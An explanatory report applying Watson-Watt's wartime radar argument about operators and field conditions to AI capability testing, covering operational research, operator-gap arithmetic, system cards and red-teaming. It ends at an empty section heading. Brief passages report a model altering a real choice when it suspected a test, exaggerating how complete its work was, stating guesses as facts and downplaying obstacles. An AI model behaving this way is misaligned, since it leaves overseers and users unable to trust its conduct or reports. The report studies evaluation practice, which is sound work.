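# Testing AI systems with ordinary operators: Watson-Watt's argument applied to capability evaluation

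## What did Watson-Watt argue, and did radar bear it out?

Most of the people who test AI systems at AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators are specialists. They know how to word a request, which tools to connect, and when an answer looks wrong. Most later users know much less. A system can therefore do very well in the laboratory and badly at a claims desk or on a hospital ward, and a buyer who has only the laboratory result will not expect the difference. Should an AI system that does well only when experts operate it be tested with the people who will use it? The question predates AI. Robert Watson-Watt (1892–1973), who led the development of British radar in the 1930s, held that an elegant device is not necessarily a good weapon, because its worth depends on field conditions and on the people who operate, maintain and repair it.

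### The terms

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do. Testers usually score it as the share of tasks the system completes. *Elicitation* is the work they do to get the system's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. An *expert red-teamer* is a skilled tester who looks for harmful or dangerous behaviour. An *ordinary operator* is a member of staff or the public who is typical of the system's intended users and has their usual training. *Operator conditions* are the skill, time, equipment and support that users actually have, and the pressure they are under.

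In an invented example, an insurer wants a model to help sort claims. With no human user, the model sorts 85 of 100 claims correctly, so its *standalone score* is 85%. The insurer's clerks then sort the same claims with the model's help and get 60 right, while engineers who work with the model every day get 80 right, so the *assisted scores* are 60% and 80%. The *operator gap* is the assisted score of expert operators minus that of ordinary operators, on the same tasks and the same system, so here it is 20 points. (This is not an established term.) *Uplift* is the assisted score minus the score of similar people working without the system. Clerks who work without the model get 50 right, so the uplift for clerks is 10 points.

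None of the other numbers can be inferred from the 85, and the uplift can't be inferred from the operator gap either. A system could have no operator gap and still be useless, if everyone did equally well with it but no better than without it.

The word "expert" can also mean either someone who knows the subject well enough to recognise a correct answer or someone who knows the tool well enough to get one. A senior doctor who has never used a chatbot is an expert only in the first sense, while a software engineer who uses chatbots all day may know no medicine. In this report, a *novice* is someone with little or no experience of the subject of the task, regardless of their experience with AI. An experiment that replaces doctors with laypeople and also replaces practised users with first-time users can find a large drop in performance without showing which change caused it.

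### The argument, step by step

The exact wording about the elegant device remains untraced, which is why it stands here in paraphrase and without quotation marks. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A weapon exists to bring about some result in the field. For an early-warning radar the result is an intercepted bomber. A clear echo on a screen is worth nothing if nobody acts on it.
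2. The apparatus alone does not produce the result. Somebody has to read it, often when tired or hurried, somebody has to keep it in tune, and somebody has to mend it with the parts at hand.
3. The performance of the apparatus on the bench, with its designer at the controls, therefore does not settle its value. A cruder set may achieve more if the available people can get more out of it.
4. A designer cannot work out from the bench what those people will manage. Designers must go and study field conditions, and the competence of those who operate, maintain and repair the equipment.

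The first two steps need little defense. The argument depends mainly on the third, which is an empirical claim. If every device lost the same amount of performance between its designer and the ordinary operator, bench tests would overstate its performance but still pick the right device. They can pick the wrong one only when devices lose different amounts.

Watson-Watt's sourced statements show similar thinking. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), the fullest official record of the subject, reproduces a definition of operational research from his memoir, *Three Steps to Victory* (1957). He defined it as the scientific investigation of actual operations, "current, recent or impending", at the request of the people responsible for them, with the explicit aim of making similar operations more effective and economical. Under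 this definition, the object of study is the whole operation, including the equipment.

Watson-Watt applied the same outlook to American air defence, which the US Secretary of War asked him to examine after the attack on Pearl Harbor. He found "insufficient organization applied to technically inadequate equipment used in exceptionally difficult conditions", according to *OR, DevOps, and LFI*, a Surfing Complexity blog post on a chapter by Erik Rau about wartime operations research in the United States. Only one of those three faults was in the equipment. He recommended that the Americans adopt British techniques, including operational research, along with British technology.

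His own account of radar from the end of the war fits his argument less neatly. Watson-Watt (1945), in *British Radar in WW2*, conceded that in almost any other circumstances engineers would have rejected the first radar network as inefficient. Its stations floodlit the whole sky in front of them with radio waves, which wasted more power than a narrow beam would have. He admitted that his team could not make a powerful narrow beam in 1935, but insisted that they would have chosen floodlighting anyway, because the first need was a constant watch over the entire coastline. This supports his argument, since a field requirement took priority over elegance. Yet the lesson he called most important was that a country needs many scientists free to pursue their own questions more than it needs large establishments building equipment to fixed requirements, and that lesson does not involve operators.

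Watson-Watt also spoke of "the cult of the imperfect", which Cortes (2026), in *The Strategy of the Boffins*, explains as a rule about time. The rule is to deliver a good enough system as early as possible rather than spend months perfecting it. This is separate from his argument about ordinary operators, because a device built quickly may be easy or very hard to use. Cortes also gives much of the credit for thinking of radar as part of a whole defence system to the committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, a chemist and former pilot who advised the Air Ministry, so the argument was not Watson-Watt's alone.

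Watson-Watt's argument had a serious opponent in Vannevar Bush, who headed American weapons research during the war. Bush wanted to keep the analysis of equipment in use away from the office that developed it. He wrote that the two points of view do not "often mix to advantage". According to Surfing Complexity, he had nothing against operational research itself but feared military interference with his scientists. Demand for operational research grew until he gave way and created an Office of Field Service inside his own organisation. His objection concerned who should do the field study and where they should be based, so it does not affect the first three steps of the argument.

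### How operational research began

Watson-Watt's team started experiments on a disused airfield at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, in May 1935. By the end of July they could follow a known aircraft out to 39 miles. The device worked when the people who had built it operated it, but Britain lacked a way to use its echoes to intercept aircraft.

Two groups worked on that problem before the war. Tizard prompted the first, a small team of RAF officers with B. G. Dickins as their scientist, which set up at Biggin Hill airfield in 1936. The team spent between eighteen months and two years working out how controllers on the ground could use radar information to steer fighters towards bombers. Cortes reports that by the end of 1936 these trials had convinced the RAF that it could intercept 90% of daylight raids, provided that the attackers kept to a constant height, which real bombers did not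 have to do. In the annual exercise of 1934, before radar, fighters had intercepted two attackers in five.

The other group, led by E. C. Williams, worked at Bawdsey Manor, the research station to which the radar team had moved. An early station measured an aircraft's distance to within a mile or two, but measured direction so poorly that its plot might be as much as 20 miles out. To correct this, staff in a central filter room used a method called "filtering". They compared the distances from several stations, fixed the aircraft's position where they crossed, and passed the result to the people directing the fighters. Williams's team flew test flights, plotted the tracks on paper, and measured the errors. This work became known as "operational research" at the time of the 1938 air exercises. The name seems to have come from A. P. Rowe, who was then in charge at Bawdsey.

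In the summer of 1939 the RAF ran the filter room itself in a major exercise for the first time, while Williams's scientists observed. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, found the scientists so useful that he asked for a permanent section at his headquarters. The Air Ministry history gives several reasons for this unusual posting of civilians. One, similar to Watson-Watt's argument, is that the service's technical officers cared more about the equipment itself than about the wider implications of its use. Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar* describes the basic difficulty with any new weapon as bringing together the person who knows what is technically possible and the person who knows what the fighting requires.

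### Scientists against operators

The most direct evidence for Watson-Watt's view comes from Williams's team. To measure the radar stations' errors, the team had to judge the skill of the people reading the screens. Among them, the RAF personnel, who had been observing for two or three hours a day over six months, were better operators than the Bawdsey scientists.

The Air Ministry account of this result contains no scores and no count of operators. After six months of daily practice, the RAF observers were experts in using the tool, so the comparison was not between experts and ordinary people. The scientists knew how the set worked inside, but that did not make up for their lack of hours at the screen. The finding is therefore evidence against any test in which a system's builders stand in for its practised users, but it does not show that a beginner would have done as well as either group.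 For AI, the nearest parallel to the scientists is a developer's research engineer, who may understand a model's training in detail and still use it less well than a paralegal who has worked with it every working day for months.

Practice had limits too, though Watson-Watt and the Air Ministry history disagree about how well operators learned to count the aircraft in a formation. This was among the hardest tasks, since the operator had to infer the number from the flicker of a single echo. Watson-Watt wrote that with close study and wide experience, observers, particularly those of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force (WAAF), learned to estimate formations of up to 100 or 150 aircraft to within about 10%. The Air Ministry history says that nobody ever solved the problem satisfactorily, though it agrees that only long experience helped. Watson-Watt was writing in a popular science magazine in September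 1945 and had every reason to be proud of the work, so his 10% is best taken as what the best observers could do on a good day.

### Failures that were not the operators' fault

One famous early failure of radar is not evidence for testing with ordinary operators, although it appears to be. In September 1936 radar had its first trial in an air exercise, before an audience that included Tizard, Dowding and the Secretary of State for Air. Flying boats acting as an enemy force turned towards Bawdsey. Hanbury Brown (1994), who was one of the three men at the screens, recalled in *Robert Watson-Watt, the Father of Radar* that they saw nothing until the first weak echoes appeared, at about the moment when everyone in the room could hear the engines.

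The three operators were radar scientists, so unskilled users cannot explain the 1936 fiasco, and the scientists had not made a mistake either. Hanbury Brown and his colleagues soon found that the transmitter was putting out too little power, and once they had corrected it the station did much better over the next few days. Only one of the five planned stations had been ready, and nobody had tested it properly. A decent engineering check would have caught the hardware fault without any ordinary operators. The reporting link also failed. A device meant to show each aircraft as a bright spot on a map at Fighter Command was so unreliable that the staff gave it up and used the telephone.

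Field conditions could also make an instrument inaccurate even when its user made no mistakes. The air position indicator, which kept a running record of a bomber's position, read too high in the Lancaster because it overheated. After modification, its probable error fell below 3% of the distance flown.

Sometimes radar was of little use because the organisation around the set was inadequate. An American army radar plotted the Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor, but no warning followed because, according to Hanbury Brown, there was no effective system for assessing the plots and reporting the results. Britain's night fighters had a similar problem in 1940. They carried radar, but the crews needed very precise directions from the ground to get close enough to use it, and the coastal stations could not track aircraft inland. In the raids of September and October 1940, the defences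 destroyed fewer than one bomber in 200, and anti-aircraft guns accounted for nearly all of those.

In October 1940 the RAF received the first ground radar built for directing night fighters. Within a few months crews and controllers had worked out and learned a procedure, and in May 1941 radar-equipped fighters shot down about 100 bombers, while anti-aircraft guns shot down 30. Hanbury Brown's figures cannot separate the effect of the new radar from that of practice, since both arrived together. They do show that the airborne set could have been badly misjudged in either direction. A test of the set alone would have been far too hopeful about its performance in 1940, and judging it by that autumn's results would have meant rejecting the principal weapon of the following spring.

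### Gee-H and Oboe

Two radar aids for bombing, Oboe and Gee-H, provide the closest thing in the record to a comparison of two devices. With Oboe, ground stations did most of the work. One station kept the aircraft on a fixed track and warned the pilot when he strayed, and a second measured the distance and signalled when to release the bombs. This demanded little of the crew, but a pair of stations could handle only one aircraft at a time. With Gee-H, the aircraft carried the main transmitter and receiver, two ground stations acted as beacons, and the crew took the measurements. Many aircraft could use it at once.

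Gee-H and Oboe were equally accurate in theory, but according to the Air Ministry history, Gee-H lost some of its value in practice because the strain fell on the aircrew, whereas Oboe placed it on experienced operators in ground stations. Measuring pulses was easier in a hut in England than in an aircraft over the Ruhr. This closely matches Watson-Watt's third step, that systems equal in theory can differ in practice because of who has to operate them and where.

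However, the case is weaker than it first looks, because no figure in the history isolates the effect of crew strain. Gee-H also had a slightly shorter range, which limited its use until 1944, when mobile stations on the Continent brought Germany within reach. By the following winter it was doing very well. Its average systematic error in formation attacks was 375 yards, while Oboe marking in the attacks on French and Belgian railways had been accurate to about 330 yards. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and the targets differed, but they are no evidence of a large handicap. An analysis from the last months of the war found that Gee-H bombing had improved considerably, mostly through better handling of the equipment and tighter formation flying after continued practice.

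The RAF had also reduced the number of people who needed the skill. Only a quarter to a third of the aircraft in these formations carried Gee-H. The other crews dropped their bombs when they saw the leader drop his.

A third aid, H2S, required more of its users than the other two. It was a self-contained radar that showed a rough picture of the ground below, in which the operator had to recognise a town. From early trials and training flights, Bomber Command's research section forecast that "the average operator" would, over a series of runs, drop half his bombs within the mean radius of the town's main built-up area. This standard was modest, and notable for being set for the average operator.

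In August 1944 the command tried a full-scale raid on Brunswick in which crews bombed blind on their own H2S sets, without specialist crews marking the target. It failed, mainly because the crews had been flying short-range daylight attacks and had hardly practised with the equipment. The Air Ministry historians judged it "a failure as an experiment rather than a failure as an idea". That may be right, but one could equally hold that the raid accurately measured what that force could do with H2S that month, which a commander would want to know before ordering another such raid. The command never managed to repeat the trial, so it did not find out whether ordinary crews with their own sets could match a force led by specialists. Testing AI systems with ordinary operators raises the same difficulty, because a poor result may reflect either the system or the participants' lack of practice, and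 one cannot tell which from a single trial.

### Who counted as ordinary

These operators were service personnel whom the RAF had selected, taught and drilled, so they were not ordinary in the sense of being untrained members of the public. The operational researchers spent much of their time on this selection and training.

The first filterers were wireless operators who were non-commissioned officers. Many did the job poorly, and they lacked the authority to overrule the people at the radar stations, so in 1940 the researchers recommended that filterers hold commissions. The personnel centre that then chose recruits had only a vague idea of what the work required and believed that stockbrokers would suit it best. The officers it chose were "of high, but not the right calibre". The researchers worked with the psychological laboratory at Cambridge to devise selection tests of intelligence,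 character and attainment. They also designed training for WAAF plotters who were new to the work, and in 1941 rebuilt the course so that plotters understood the stages of the system before and after their own. Watson-Watt took particular pride in the WAAF radar operators and, according to Hanbury Brown, spoke about them at length at a 1951 hearing on inventors' awards.

Training could matter more than any refinement of equipment. Bomber Command's researchers studied Halifax pilots who went missing in 1942. Pilots with fewer than three introductory trips, either as second pilot or on easier sorties, had lasted about two operations against main targets, while those with six had lasted about eight. The sample contains only pilots who were lost, so it gives no loss rate, and better pilots may have received more preparation. The command nonetheless changed its rules so that every new Halifax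 captain first got training flights, two or three sorties as second pilot, and two minelaying operations.

Watson-Watt's argument rests on a record in which "ordinary" meant a trained person with a supervisor, a manual and several hours a day at the equipment. Hospital staff who take a course and spend months with a diagnostic tool fit that description, but a member of the public who asks a chatbot about a chest pain does not. Both count as ordinary operators, because the definition specifies the training that such people *normally* have, and most of the public normally has none. The radar record doesn't show how large the operator gap would be for the public, but it does suggest that the gap depends on training, and so partly on the institution that deploys a device.

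The researchers also worked on fitting the equipment to the people who used it. In the late summer of 1940, after mass raids had at times overwhelmed the radar chain, they measured how much traffic each link could carry, from the operator at the screen to the plotter at the map, to find the weakest. In their report, they asked designers to pay more attention to the comfort and convenience of the user. With the Cambridge psychologists, they produced letters and numbers that staff could read from further away. They also proposed better plotting counters, which Fighter Command approved in principle but never introduced because it already had so many of the old ones.

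Watson-Watt's last concern was maintenance. The researchers persuaded Fighter Command to let every radar station stop for an hour's maintenance each day. This left a deliberate gap in the country's air defences, but they argued that random breakdowns had been causing a greater loss of cover, which no trial of a freshly tuned set could have revealed.

### Three trials for one device

By the middle of the war Bomber Command's researchers had a regular procedure for new navigation and bombing aids. It began with trials at a special unit, which established the device's accuracy, its limits and the training it would require. The researchers then collected average crews' results during training to see whether the programme was adequate. Finally, they measured performance on real operations. The phases often overlapped. Modern armed forces similarly separate developmental tests from operational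 ones.

The procedure is useful because its three phases separately test what the device can do, what typical people can learn to do with it, and what those people achieve in combat. A capability evaluation with heavy elicitation resembles the first phase, and Watson-Watt's complaint applies to anyone who stops there.

The third phase also needed a measurement that did not depend on the operators' own reports. In the summer of 1941 the Prime Minister's statistical staff compared crews' claims with photographs from night raids over two months. They found that only about a quarter of the bombers whose crews claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. Many crews did not know where they were, because they were flying at night over a blacked-out country and navigating mainly by dead reckoning, so their false claims were not necessarily lies. People who use an AI system may likewise be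 sincere but wrong about how well it has served them.

### A worked example

The choice of test operators can change which device looks better. In a hypothetical comparison, device A succeeds for 90% of experts and 50% of ordinary operators, while device B succeeds for 80% of experts and 70% of ordinary operators. Experts make up 5% of the users.

| | Experts | Ordinary operators | Operator gap | All users |
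|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 52% |
| Device B | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 70.5% |

The last column weights each group's score by the group's size. For A the sum is 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 50 = 52, and for B it is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 70 = 70.5. A would score ten points higher than B in a test with experts alone, but 18.5 points lower in use.

A's success rate is 10 points higher than B's with experts and 20 points lower with ordinary operators. If *p* is the experts' share of users, A does better overall only when 10*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), which means that more than two-thirds of users must be experts. If both devices instead had an operator gap of 20 points, A would succeed for 70% of ordinary operators and B for 60%. A would then lead by 10 points whatever the mix of users, and the expert test would have chosen correctly. However large the operator gaps are,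 they can change the ranking only if they are unequal.

Training could also make the two devices equal if a course raised ordinary operators' performance with A from 50% to about 70% and B's users learned nothing more in the meantime. Whoever pays for the course would have to decide whether it is worth the price.

The arithmetic holds only if every user makes the same number of attempts, all successes are worth the same, and a failure merely wastes time. Real cases break these assumptions. If one success by one skilled attacker is enough to do the damage, an average over all users is the wrong measure. The arithmetic also requires each user to work the device personally, which Bomber Command avoided. A pair of Oboe stations could guide only one aircraft at a time, so the command gave Oboe to a few specialist crews, who dropped flares and marker bombs for the hundreds of aircraft behind them.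 Dickins, by then in charge of the command's research section, had proposed the scheme. With specialists doing the skilled work, the ordinary bomb-aimer needed only to see a coloured light and aim at it.

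## What does a test run by experts measure?

The tests that AI developers publish mostly resemble Bomber Command's first phase, the trials at a special unit. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a test into parts. The testers choose a capability and a task that stands for it, and they specify the exact system, its tools and its computing budget. They also choose the inputs, who or what will judge the outputs, and a measure of success. The framework excludes studies of a system's effects on people already using it, which it classes as impact evaluations. On that definition, even a careful capability evaluation could not detect an operator gap.

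### How a laboratory runs the test

Developers report their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows how one leading company does this. Anthropic released a successor ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which has stronger safeguards and is available to the general public. Only vetted organisations get direct access to Mythos.

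Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but outside specialists wrote many of the biology tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped develop two long, multi-step virology tasks. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied a puzzle in which the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an undescribed experiment. The model must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones to score as high as possible. Dyno had never published the data, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. Since 2018 Dyno had also given the puzzle to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, so Anthropic could compare the model's results with theirs.

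Few customers would go to the lengths Anthropic did to get the model's best performance. For the RNA puzzle, the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, the usual scientific software and a limit of a million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Anthropic ran eight attempts. In a second version, it also gave the model eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, told it to improve on them, and raised the limits to 24 hours and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when it had the reports.

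Refusals had been lowering scores, so Anthropic also changed the model for some of the tests. The red-teamers and several automated tests used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to decline harmful requests. It still sometimes refused. Anthropic suspects that this version also had worse scientific judgement than the released model, so using it may have hidden some abilities while revealing others.

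Dyno graded the models' answers to the RNA puzzle with the rubric it uses for people. Anthropic had set two thresholds in advance, the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best human score, and compared the model's average with each. The average exceeded the first threshold for both prediction and design. One of the eight prediction attempts beat the best human, so anyone who saw only that attempt would overestimate the model's average performance.

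Other tests used automatic marking. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks, where Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was 0.80. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. However, Anthropic warns that the marking scheme for one of its biology tests can reject a workable design and pass one that would do nothing, and it plans to drop that test.

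All this effort is meant to help Anthropic make a yes-or-no decision about whether a model has crossed a line beyond which it needs stronger safeguards. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows the same logic. It groups tests by whether they help to assess a "High" or a "Critical" level of ability in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### Why the testers should be good

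A tester who gets a system to do something has shown that the system can do it, but a tester who fails has shown only that they couldn't get it to do so with their prompts, tools and budget. The best result is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do, and a weak tester sets that bound too low. Someone else may beat it a month later with a better tool or some extra training. A developer who wants to rule out a danger needs a bound as close as possible to what the most capable attacker could achieve, and so needs the strongest elicitation available.

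Testing a model at only one setting can miss a good deal of its ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on easy questions with more and with less reasoning before the answer. On a single try, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got 55% right with minimum reasoning and 83.8% at the high setting. A tester who used only the minimum setting would have missed about a third of what the model could do. For another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, low and very high effort made no real difference. Testers could not have known which model the setting would affect without trying both settings.

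Some dangers require expert testers because the imagined attackers are experts. For example, Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists, and members of the public could not stand in for such a team in a test.

Expertise also affects how testers mark answers. In the biology red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and confident figures that were guesses. A layperson could easily have marked such answers as successes. Unskilled testers can therefore credit a system with abilities it lacks, as well as miss abilities it has.

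In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise current safety tests for leaving out the user, but acknowledge that automated tests are fast and reproducible. Studies with human participants can take months, and the developer may have a new model by then.

An expert's failure still doesn't prove that an ability is absent. Anthropic calls getting the most scientific help out of a model "a challenging and error-prone process, even for expert researchers" who have long experience with such models. A model might also perform differently because it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor cheema notes that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, the model's internal states suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this influence a real choice.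 For Mythos 5.1, the figure was 35%. The audit tested conduct rather than ability, and the figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, but it is another reason to treat a low score as a lower bound.

### What the result leaves open about typical use

A test run by experts shows what is possible under certain conditions, and careful developers name those conditions. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A government planning its defences should assume that somebody will supply the tools and access. A small firm that wants its one IT technician to find security flaws in its network can conclude much less, because the technician may have neither and may not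 know what to ask for.

Typical use differs from laboratory testing in almost every respect. Members of the public use Fable with its safeguards on, whereas many of the biology testers used a version without safeguards. They type whatever prompt comes to mind. Nobody supplies eight graded reports from earlier attempts or marks the answer.

The operator's ability to spot errors in the model's replies may matter most. Anthropic's red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then readily revised the plans. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught the errors more often, while others carried them into their work. The same model therefore produced better or worse work depending on who was reading its replies. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened, and its red-teamers were not a sample of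 the public, so this is a pattern that trained observers noticed rather than a measured gap between expert and ordinary operators.

### One try, eight tries and every try

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the expert and the casual user can end up. Suppose that a system has the chance *p* of getting a task right on any one attempt, and that someone makes *k* attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

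1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and the chance that every attempt succeeds is

*p*^*k*.

For *p* = 0.6 the two quickly move apart:

| Attempts | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 13.0% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 1.7% |

An expert who can recognise a right answer can ask eight times and keep a success, which raises the success rate to nearly 99.9%. A user who accepts the first reply gets a right answer 60% of the time. A clerk who puts eight claims a day through the system and checks none of them needs every reply to be right, and the chance of a day without a mistake is 1.7%.

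The extra attempts are worth nothing unless somebody can tell the answers apart. Take a user who always accepts a right answer, accepts a wrong one with probability *f*, and asks again after each rejection. On any try this user accepts a right answer with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. If the user goes on until some answer seems acceptable, it will be right with probability

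*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.6, a user who catches every wrong answer (*f* = 0) is certain to end up with a right one, given enough tries. A user who catches half of them ends up with a right answer 75% of the time. A user who catches none always accepts the first answer, which is right 60% of the time. In this example, the expert's advantage comes entirely from knowing the subject well enough to reject wrong answers.

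Both formulas for *k* attempts assume that the attempts are independent and that *p* is the same each time. Real systems often break these assumptions. A system that always solves 60 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 40 also averages 60%. After eight attempts at every task, it has still solved only those 60, and has solved them every time, so repetition hasn't helped the expert or hurt the clerk. Finding out where a real system lies between the two extremes requires running it repeatedly on the same tasks.

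### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote test questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They started with AI models' mistakes that people had shared on social media, identified the simple skills involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four runs.

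The team then added close variants of each original question, for example with different names or a different layout. Four people tried every original question without a calculator or any other help, and the team dropped those that fewer than three of them solved. After further checks, 544 questions remained, in 136 families of four. A little over half the questions include an image. People had answered the surviving originals correctly 90.8% of the time, typically taking about a minute per question.

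The team put every question to 18 models six times, with no tools and no follow-up, and a further model marked the answers. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. The stricter measure counts a family as passed only if the model gets all four questions right on four runs each, 16 correct answers in all. On that measure the same five averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences on one try became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on 16 out of 16. (Some of that came from refusals, which counted as failures. Had they counted as correct, its stricter score would have been about four points higher.)

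The team used six runs of each question to estimate the chance of four correct answers in a row. They took every possible set of four runs and calculated the share with no errors. If four of the six answers were right, only one of the 15 possible sets had no errors, so the estimate was one in 15.

The results also provide a check on the independence assumption. The next table shows what the two formulas give for each model's average single-try score, with *k* = 4, beside what Kelly and colleagues measured.

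| Model | One try | At least one of four: formula | Measured | All four: formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 97.9% | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 69.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 99.0% | 83.6% | 22.3% | 52.6% |

In each case, the formulas overestimate the gain from trying again and underestimate consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost nothing from three more tries because it got the same few questions wrong nearly every time. Across the models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-out-of-16 measure came from questions a model failed on all six runs, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right.

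An expert who only repeats the same question eight times may therefore not reach 99.9%. A good tester who sees the same wrong answer three times rewords the question, splits it up or connects a tool, which changes *p* itself. The variants give some reason to think that this works. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had only one troublesome question, and the model got the other three right on every run. This evidence is only suggestive, because the variants are slightly different questions, sometimes with different answers, and the team did not test whether rewording a failed question leads the model to answer it correctly.

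A casual user would often have found the wrong answers hard to notice. An AI judge classed 40% of the models' failures as near misses, such as a count that was off by one. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in only 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The team did not check how often the models hedge when they are right, so even when a model expresses doubt, that may be little help in spotting a wrong answer.

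These figures don't give the error rate in everyday use. The team chose questions that models had answered wrongly, although 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the team had finished writing them. People might not have met the strict standard either. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each question right, and errors were independent, they would get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time, with one attempt at each. The exam had no human users, so it cannot measure an operator gap. But it shows that a high score on one attempt can hide failures that matter a great deal to anyone who relies on the system without checking it.

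### What expert red-teaming finds

An expert red-teamer can follow up a strange answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. Anthropic's panel for Mythos 5.1 included specialists in biological and chemical defence, virology and biosecurity. They developed dangerous scenarios with the model's help and rated how much it had contributed. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for the rare insight of a world-leading expert.

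The biologists gave the model a median rating of 2, which means its help saves an expert meaningful time. They described it as very strong at reviewing the scientific literature, but found that it seldom had new ideas and tended to arrive at the same design however they prompted it. It almost never invented a reference, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had concluded, and only someone who knew the field would notice. The model scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology questions, and nobody could have seen these weaknesses from that score alone.

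The ratings are less reliable than the observations. Two of the chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. When three specialists' ratings span most of the scale, the result depends heavily on who was on the panel, or perhaps on how each of them used the model.

Anthropic also ran an exercise that comes closer to separating knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the tool. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The plant disease teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best general microbiology team beat one of the plant disease teams on every measure.

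On this task, the model seems to have made up for much of the knowledge the generalists lacked. But every team had help from an expert in the tool. No team of biologists used the model without that help, so the exercise cannot show how much of the result was due to it. A hospital or farm ministry that buys the same model will not get an expert with it. Five teams is also a very small sample.

### The missing comparison

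Red-teaming rarely shows what the same people could have done without the system. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teamers usually stop as soon as harmful output appears. This leaves open whether anybody could act on the output, and whether a search engine would have served as well. They want such studies to include at least three conditions: people with their ordinary tools, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. If a study leaves out people with ordinary tools, a tester may blame the system for information they could have found anyway. Testing the system alone is necessary to tell whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its answer.

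That complaint only partly fits Anthropic's practice. Its red-teamers continued their scenarios well beyond the first alarming reply, and its scale includes a comparison, since 0 means no better than a textbook or a simple search. But that comparison relies on the reviewer's judgment. In the crop disease exercise, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team attempted it without one.

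The same gap remained in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a similar exercise from the system card for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' 16-hour reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. These are guesses about something that did not happen, made by people who had just spent two days with the model or had just read its output. They are still better than nothing, since experts presumably know roughly how long their work takes. Uplift trials, which Anthropic lists among its methods, measure the difference by having some participants work without the system.

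The teams in that exercise also reported significant operational problems, partly caused by the product and its tools rather than the model. Mowshowitz thinks it was right to leave the model below the higher biological threshold, but doubts that this method would give warning before someone works out how to get around the models' weaknesses.

Red-teaming can also miss harm that involves no attack. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate the collections of prompts that red-teamers use. The paper concludes that the practitioners' idea of risk tends to overlook the setting, the kind of interaction and the particular user. Military and computer security gave the field its picture of the threat as a hostile person trying to break a system. That picture leaves out people who ask an innocent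 question about a medicine, omit a crucial detail and follow the reply, although they far outnumber the attackers.

Anthropic now relies more on use than on tests to judge whether a model could replace its researchers. It did not run its automated AI research tasks for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had passed the highest human scores on many of them. Instead, it looked mainly at its researchers' daily use of the model. There, the model often exaggerated how complete its work was and stated guesses as facts when they were easy to check. This is evidence from the field, much as Watson-Watt wanted, but it comes from people who build language models rather than from ordinary operators.

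## How much performance is lost when ordinary people use the system?

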